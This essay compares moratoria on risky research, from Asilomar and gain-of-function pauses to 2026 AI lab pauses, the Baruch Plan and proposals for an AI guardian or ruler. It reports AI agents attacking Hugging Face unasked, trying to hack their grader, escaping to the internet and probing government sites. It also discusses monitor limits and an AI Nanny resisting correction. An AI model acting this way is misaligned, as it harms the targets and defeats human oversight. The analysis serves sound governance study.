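In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Several signatories were giving up their own work. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done the pioneering experiments the year before, both signed, even though scientists gain a great deal from being first.

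Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, but Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had observed it. This is fairly likely, because few laboratories had the necessary skills, the people in them knew one another, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to publish evidence of the breach to get credit for the work.

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank with safeguards. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, issued a version of the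 scheme as rules for everyone it funded.

One laboratory used the delay to breed a gut bacterium that bile salts killed and that needed nutrients it would hardly find outside the lab. Other biologists tested the danger directly and found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus. From 1979, NIH loosened its rules as such results came in, which is how Parson recommends loosening them. By 1982, patients were using human insulin made by altered bacteria.

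The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments probably prevented no disaster, since the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for it, came to regret doing so. But nobody knew in 1974 how safe the experiments were, so the later evidence doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake. The delay was also short, lasting seven months until the Asilomar meeting and somewhat longer for the riskiest work.

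A fairer complaint is that the scientists mostly consulted themselves. They left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar and had no plan for neighbours who disagreed. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments. A panel of residents who didn't work in the field heard evidence for months and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions. The council agreed in 1977. NIH still applies rules that developed from those issued in 1976. Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary.

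### Viruses made more dangerous

Unlike the biologists of 1974, who roughly agreed about what worried them, virologists have never agreed about gain-of-function research. The term loosely covers experiments that may make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease.

In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters thought the work would show which wild strains to watch. Critics feared a leak that could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause of 60 days. The pause lasted a year while governments reviewed their safety rules, and then the researchers themselves ended it.

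The US government ordered the next pause after its laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu in 2014 and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause initially covered 21 projects, but NIH later exempted about half of them, including work on mice needed to test MERS treatments.

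Grant officials had to decide which experiments the pause covered, and they relied on researchers to tell them what had happened. EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation, passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016, NIH officials accepted that EcoHealth's planned work on bat coronaviruses fell outside the pause, on condition that it report any altered virus that grew much faster than the original. In 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this.

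The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a panel to review risky projects one by one. The panel met in private and saw only a handful of proposals. In 2019, *Science* revealed that the panel had approved further work by the two teams that had altered H5N1.

In 2024, the government announced a broader policy that would take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH halted dozens of projects. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, leaving the pause with no clear end.

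These halts have produced review procedures but hardly any agreement about the risk. The biologists at Asilomar disagreed about questions they could test in a sealed room with weakened bacteria, but settling the argument over enhanced flu would require releasing the virus, which nobody is allowed to do. A halt is more likely to end well if the people who stop can name a safe test that would change their minds.

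### Edited embryos

Gene-editing tools can change the DNA of a human embryo, and any child born from that embryo could pass the change to later generations. In December 2015, an international summit of scientists concluded that it would be irresponsible to start such a pregnancy until people had resolved the safety questions and broadly agreed that it was acceptable. The summit said that editing embryos in the laboratory could continue. The same month, Congress barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for clinical trials involving edited embryos, and it has kept renewing the ban.

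Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 96 countries' policies in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited heritable genome editing, five of them with possible exceptions. None explicitly permitted it.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos despite calls for a halt. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and they may have differed between cells. There was also little medical reason for the attempt, because doctors could already safely prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child.

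The checks on He's work failed. Chinese investigators found that He had forged an ethics review. Several scientists abroad knew something of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none stopped him or warned the public. A journalist from *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a public registry after the twins had been born. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

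He Jiankui cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies in support of his project to edit human embryos. In that report, the Academies had allowed that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, but he met almost none of them. When a committee sets out conditions for ending a halt, an eager researcher may decide that they have been met. It takes only one such researcher to break the halt, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

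Restraint on heritable genome editing has held up fairly well. After He Jiankui created gene-edited babies, scientists condemned him almost unanimously and he went to prison. In May 2025, several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium. But commercial pressure is growing. Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million that year to study whether embryo editing can be safe, and other companies are interested too.

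### Mirror life

The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and in principle someone could build a whole bacterium from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, which would be made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by their molecules' shape, so a mirror bacterium might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. If it found enough nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, it might spread through much of the living world. The warning came with a technical report of about 300 pages, and the scientists thought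 building such an organism was at least a decade away.

Some of the scientists had a stake in the research they wanted halted. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had held a grant to work towards a mirror cell, and she abandoned the work. The scientists asked funders not to pay for mirror organisms and colleagues not to make them without strong evidence that they would be safe. They did not seek to restrict research on mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

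Mirror life presents the dilemma of control at an early stage. Very few people had careers or factories that depended on it, so change was easy, and the scientists believed they could foresee the harm by reasoning from known biology. They still disagree about where to stop. Meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 addressed which steps towards a mirror cell are harmless by themselves. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help drug makers but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror bacterium. Restraint that starts at the last step may come too late, but starting much earlier would block more useful research and persuade fewer chemists.

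No inspectors look for mirror life, and any who did could find little yet. No one has yet been both able and determined to break the halt, so its good record so far is weak evidence of whether it would hold against someone who was.

### Were the abandoned technologies worth having?

Two surveys suggest that restraint is more common than most people think. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how common it is partly because unbuilt technologies leave little behind. Few people, for example, have heard of the American attempts to build nuclear-powered bombers. AI Impacts, a research group, has collected cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, technologies that people could have profited from but did not pursue. They include geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect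 volunteers.

People may have abandoned many of the technologies on such lists because they were no good. A nuclear-powered bomber needs heavy shielding for its crew, and long-range missiles could soon do the same job more simply. When President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, the country had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that germs would be much use. Neither decision shows that a government would give up a technology it badly wanted.

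A made-up example shows how far this could mislead. Suppose 100 technologies have alarmed people. Seventy would have earned little, and developers drop 60 of those for ordinary reasons. The other 30 are very attractive, and restraint stops three of them. Someone surveying all 100 would count 63 abandoned technologies and might conclude that a determined society can usually stop a technology, even though restraint stopped only one in ten of the attractive ones.

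AI Impacts tries to avoid this by looking for cases where the incentive was large, and some of its examples meet that test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, faster vaccine trials could have been worth enormous sums and healthy volunteers came forward, but regulators still held back. Much of the world also built far fewer nuclear power stations than it could have. These cases show that societies can turn down valuable technologies, but not that they choose the right ones to turn down, since both refusals may have led to deaths.

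The biological halts look less impressive by the same test. Recombinant DNA was the most valuable of the four technologies, and scientists halted it for the shortest time. Heritable editing has faced restrictions for far longer, but most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one, and mirror bacteria have no customers. A halt may last longer partly because people want the technology less.

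In the biologists' favour, each case involved people who could do the work and wanted to (Boyer, the flu teams, He and Adamala), and most of them stopped. They also depended on grants and journals, so funders and publishers could put pressure on them. AI companies pay for their own research and can profit from a discovery without publishing it.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

Early appeals for a halt in AI changed little. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. In October 2025, a shorter statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it.

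Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The Asilomar halt partly supports him, since it worked because biologists had useful things to do with the time. But governments could have used a pause in 2023 to prepare inspections and laws, which did not require an advanced model.

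The American government imposed the first interruptions of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These halts restricted use, but the companies could continue development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter that month asking for help to slow automated AI development. The letter said that the world did not yet have the tools to slow the whole field deliberately, which an Off Switch is meant to provide.

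OpenAI then voluntarily stopped some training. A group of its AI agents had attacked the start-up Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. The pause covered the newest models that OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff worked with smaller ones.

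The lasting expense was monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new system adds about a fifth to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. According to Fortune (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must stop the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because it requires staff to stop when they are unsure. But the monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what drives its actions.

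A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Outsiders learned of the pause only some days after it began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company decided to pause just hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The two accounts may describe different steps, but nobody outside the company could have established when training stopped.

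OpenAI told the public that it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it also judged for itself whether that condition was met. By November, it was running its frontier training without live internet access and continually testing the barriers with its strongest models. A central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 11-day pause seems to have led to real improvements, though outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account.

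In late September, OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent at completing tasks and needed firmer limits on what it did without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales but hardly any of its standing, since by 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a released successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second in the world.

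OpenAI may have given up less than it appeared to. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that at a staff meeting Sam Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals. The article also reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company with that shortage can use idle training chips to serve customers. This doesn't show that the safety reasons were insincere, but the selection problem applies to pauses as well as to technologies.

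### Anthropic's delay

The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic had also paused some training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In a September essay, Dario Amodei then proposed slowing the whole field and promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have. Such evaluators could eventually confirm that a company had paused, which no outsider has done for any voluntary AI pause so far.

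On 30 November, he announced the larger step of delaying the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to align the model better and to protect it from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety work. Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

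Six weeks is a long delay in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which greatly reduces its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. On those figures, Anthropic waits two or three weeks for each day gained.

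A second measure may do more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Because the wait applies to each new model, the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that may go into improving AI, with an independent auditor to check the figures.

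| Measure | Source of the estimate | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Lifland | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research | Lifland | 2 weeks, to fully automated AI research |
| The same | Gould and Bostock | 37 days, to superintelligence |
| Wait 60 days | Gould and Bostock | 126 days, to superintelligence |
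| Cap capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | About a year, to an "intelligence explosion" |

These figures all come from uncertain models, and the 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The order of the results is more believable than the numbers. A company that starts one run late can keep improving its methods in the meantime, while a cap on research slows the improvement itself. Gould and Bostock explain that even the 60-day wait achieves little because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

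Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but none of Anthropic's own measures comes close to providing that. If six more generations of models stood between today's systems and superintelligence, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer. In his view, the driver should stop.

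The comparison with a driver assumes that stopping is possible and that the driver is alone on the road. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. Lifland answers that making it safe will take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so the United States should pause now and use the pause to show China that it is serious about a treaty. They disagree mostly about how fast safety research can go. The work might fit within the existing lead if the main problems take a year or two to solve, but if they take a decade, an international agreement is necessary and six weeks makes almost no difference.

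Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost Anthropic much.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the choice to the industry at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The biologists of 1974 had a similar conflict of interest. Their rules eventually became credible because NIH took them over and a city council could impose stricter ones.

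### Limits that rise with the safeguards

On the day Amodei's essay was published, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published a different plan. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Downes (2026) dismisses this as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

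Like a conditional halt on frontier AI, the Asilomar rules for recombinant DNA let work proceed once safeguards matched the risk, yet they held some experiments back for years. Whether such a scheme restrains anyone depends on who decides that the safeguards are good enough. Biologists started with strict containment and relaxed it as the danger shrank, whereas AI developers would be asking permission for something more dangerous each time.

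A limit also needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It records how badly a piece of text surprises a model. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word (or fragment of a word) that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

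A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better models score lower, so a limit on ability would be set as a minimum perplexity. This measure is attractive because developers already calculate something like it, and it falls fairly smoothly as models improve.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

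The first objection can be illustrated with two students who have read the same library and might predict the next word of a textbook equally well, though only one has practised solving problems. A company could also game the limit by leaving material like the test text out of its training data, so that its model looked weaker than it was. The third objection seems the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting without making it better at predicting text, and it is the stage that OpenAI paused in the summer after its agents ran out of control. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage the kind of training that had caused the most alarm.

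Kaplan's points are arguments against basing a limit on one number, but a limit could combine several. Lifland has a deeper doubt about any scheme that lets developers advance by demonstrating safety. He thinks the science of assessing these risks is so immature that the decisions would be contested judgement calls. He prefers caps on computing power because an auditor can count chips. Such a cap is crude because it also restrains harmless research, but a regulator can tell whether a company has obeyed it.

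### A ban in law

Governments could impose some halts by law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the magazine *Reason*, argues that the list of traits is so broad that it would cover existing products.

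The drafters face the same difficulty as the chemists who argue over mirror ribosomes. A law that forbids only finished superintelligence may apply too late, but one that forbids the steps toward it covers things people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Amodei also worries about that process, but he would slow it with a waiting period and stop only its fully automated form.

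The bill has not become law, and President Trump opposes it. After OpenAI's September pause, Condon reported, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. Voters seem less sure about pressing ahead. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* describes a poll of 6,799 likely voters in closely fought districts and states, which found 60 per cent support for a ban in key Senate contests. When voters could choose guardrails instead, they strongly preferred them to either a ban or no regulation. A group that campaigns for AI regulation commissioned the poll, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Sanders renewed his call for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

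### The halts side by side

| Halt | Who stopped | What they gave up | How anyone checked | How it ended | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Biologists worldwide, voluntarily | Seven months or more on two kinds of experiment | Informally, through colleagues and journals | Rules that matched safeguards to risk | Time to build weaker bacteria and test the danger |
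| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Researchers with US federal money | New funding for 21 projects, about half later exempt | Grant officials, relying on researchers' reports | Case-by-case review, then a new suspension in 2025 | Review procedures, but no agreement on the risk |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Nearly all scientists, with legal bans in most countries that have a policy | A treatment that few couples need | National laws, though a journalist exposed the breach | No agreed end | Wide compliance, with three known births and a prison sentence |
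| Mirror life, since 2024 | A few laboratories close to the field | Early work towards a mirror cell | No formal checks | No agreed end | A warning about ten years ahead of the technology |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | One company | 11 days of training and testing its best models | OpenAI itself | OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough | Tighter containment and a faster emergency stop |
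| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | One company | At least six weeks on one training run | Mainly Anthropic itself | Training due to start in January | Time for security work, and an estimated 2–3 days' delay to dangerous capabilities |

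## Handing control to an authority or to AI

The scientists and companies behind these halts mostly policed themselves. A society that doesn't trust itself to hold back can instead give the decision to someone or something that will. People have proposed giving it to an international authority, to a guardian machine, and to AI systems that would govern humanity or replace it. The proposals differ in how much control people would give up and whether they could take it back.

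### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it expected others to get them. The State Department asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. Another member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that oversaw them.

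In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan, a treaty banning atomic bombs with inspectors to enforce it. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so a country with a peaceful industry would already be close to a weapon. A single plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Few good scientists would want such dreary work, and inspectors could not look for a factory based on a principle they had never heard of. Intrusive inspections would also feed the suspicion that tempts countries to cheat.

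The consultants therefore wanted countries to give up the dangerous work itself. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries and companies could still do safer work. Inspection would be much easier, because any country running its own plant that could make bomb material would be in violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. The scheme relied on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. Plans for an AI Off Switch rely on advanced chips in a similar way.

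In a chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants also accepted that the Authority could never defend a plant against the army of the country around it, so they proposed spreading the plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, and the country that seized them would need at least a year to make enough bombs to influence a war. Countries could therefore take back control fairly easily. This would protect them from a bad authority, but it also meant that the Authority could not stop a great power from leaving.

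Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. In the speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would yield control of its atomic work in stages. Once an adequate system of control was operating, it would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

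Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while America still had bombs, but America would have had to scrap those bombs under Gromyko's before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

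According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side seemed inclined to change its position over the next six months. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

Baruch's attack on the veto made agreement harder, but a gentler plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946, he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, but according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes the cables, this doesn't show that he thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

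Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. It was easy for a government to vote for Baruch's proposals if it had no atomic programme to surrender.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them, so it has roughly the powers that the consultants thought would be hopeless on their own. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which suggests that inspection, along with alliances and other pressures, has worked better than the consultants expected. But inspection has not disarmed the great powers, whose rivalry was the reason for the plan.

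### The urn of inventions

Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, which governments can control. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning the materials would have been impractical, and among billions of people, some would always want to destroy a city.

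Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People are good at drawing balls but can't put them back, because a technology can't be uninvented. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball mainly by luck.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no world body can reliably solve serious problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent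 of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | Inventors set off a disaster by accident | A physics experiment has an unforeseen effect | Strict review before anyone tries the technology |
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The glass-and-battery bomb | Preventive policing |
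| Type 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing enormous harm | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | An authority that can restrain great powers |
| Type 2b | Many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming much worse than the real kind | Worldwide limits with penalties |

Bostrom considers four broad remedies: restricting technology, making people's motives less varied, preventive policing and global governance. The first two would have to work almost perfectly. If even one country continues risky research, it could discover a technology that could destroy civilisation everywhere, and education that turns 99 per cent of would-be mass murderers into decent citizens would still leave 1 per cent who might use such a technology. He therefore thinks a general defence needs much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

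The policing would have to stop almost every attempt, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose glass-and-battery bombs exist, and one person in a million tries to use one each year. Among eight billion people, that is 8,000 attempts a year. If police stopped 99 per cent of them, there would still be 80 explosions a year. To reduce this to one a decade, police could miss only one attempt in 80,000.

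Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" that might stop attacks. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would watch for suspicious behaviour, and officers would intervene within minutes. Even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, officers would respond to 80,000 false alarms and about 22 real attackers daily.

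Bostrom argues that protection against black balls is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely his hypothesis is to be true. He accepts that both measures could do great harm, and he doesn't claim that he has proved the hypothesis or that governments should build this system now.

### A tyranny with no outside

The greatest of these harms would be a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that totalitarian governments have usually softened or collapsed because less committed people succeeded the founders when they died, and because citizens could see that life was better abroad. A world government would remove the foreign comparison, and better surveillance could help leaders choose loyal successors. Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that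 a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. The figure is not based on data, but his two reasons are plausible, and both would be weaker under Bostrom's remedy.

Whether the protection is worth this danger depends on how bad a black ball would be. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance of devastation without a world authority, and a 0.1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny with one. Over a century, the chance of devastation is 39 per cent and the chance of tyranny is about 10 per cent. Tyranny could still be the greater expected loss, because it would be permanent, while civilisation could recover from the death of 15 per cent of humanity, as Europe recovered from the Black Death. If devastation destroys a tenth of the future's value and permanent tyranny destroys nine-tenths, the expected loss is about 4 per cent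 without the authority and 9 per cent with it. If the black ball would kill everyone, the expected loss without the authority rises to 39 per cent.

An authority strong enough to stop every great power would also be hard to remove from power. The proposed Atomic Development Authority would have had no army, which would have made it easy to remove but also allowed Stalin to ignore the proposal.

Governments can partly avoid this problem when a technology has a bottleneck. An authority that owned every machine for making long strands of DNA would have great power over biology but none over newspapers or elections, and its members could watch it closely because it would have only one job. Such an authority would be much safer than one that watched everyone, but it could do nothing about the glass-and-battery bomb. The case for the panopticon therefore rests on dangers that are both catastrophic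 and too simple to control at their source, and nobody yet knows of such a danger.

### The AI Nanny

A human authority could become corrupt, and rivalries between countries would divide its officials. "Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?" (2012), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, considers giving control to an AI instead. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves faster than people can follow.

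Goertzel's AI Nanny would be more intelligent than people, but not overwhelmingly. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a great many robots. Its main task would be to prevent technologies that threatened its mission, including more powerful AI, while helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. Goertzel offered the idea for discussion but did not recommend it.

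The Nanny is meant to give people time to learn how to build a safe superintelligence. An obvious objection is that a machine with power over the whole world would itself need to be safe, so its builders would first have to solve the problem they wanted to postpone.

The objection is partly right. The builders would not have to decide what the best future is, since they would only be asking the machine to keep things stable. A machine that improved slowly would also be easier to study than one that improved overnight. But several of its instructions contain the hardest parts of the original problem. To predict what a strong majority would oppose, the machine has to understand human values well and describe its plans honestly. Most people might object to a vaccination campaign described in one way and welcome it described in another, so the machine's choice of description could decide the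 result.

The AI's instructions also conflict. The rule against changing its goals protects them from drift or sabotage, but it would protect a programming mistake just as well. Goertzel wants the AI to listen to criticism, yet it might see people who tried to correct it by force as a threat to its mission. As in the theory of machine shutdown, its willingness to listen would be much less useful than a willingness to stop when told to.

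The Nanny could be worth building even if it might fail. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of ending in ruin if people build it today, but only a 5 per cent chance after two centuries of research. Leaving aside other dangers, building a Nanny first is better if its chance of causing ruin is below about 47 per cent. But if an ordinary treaty could hold for thirty years and cut the risk from superintelligence to 20 per cent, the Nanny is better than the treaty only if its chance of causing ruin is below about 16 per cent. Anyone who could make a Nanny that safe has probably already solved much of the problem of making superintelligence safe.

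Goertzel would have the Nanny cede control within 200 years to a more intelligent AI. People could influence the choice of that AI until then, but under the Nanny's original instructions they would never regain control.

It is also unclear who could legitimately switch the machine on. A company or country that built one would be taking over the world, whatever its motives. Rivals who learned of the project would have good reason to sabotage it or finish their own first. A treaty could remove this danger, but governments that could agree on a machine to enforce a halt could probably agree to halt without one.

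### AI as ruler

Some people would let AI govern permanently because they expect it to govern better. Their case resembles the one the philosopher Thomas Hobbes made in *Leviathan* (1651), that people who can't trust one another to keep the peace should submit to a sovereign who can force them to. The experiments and models of racing show that this problem is real. Human sovereigns, however, have their own ambitions and eventually die. An AI need not have relatives to favor, could consider far more evidence than any cabinet, and might apply the same rules to everyone.

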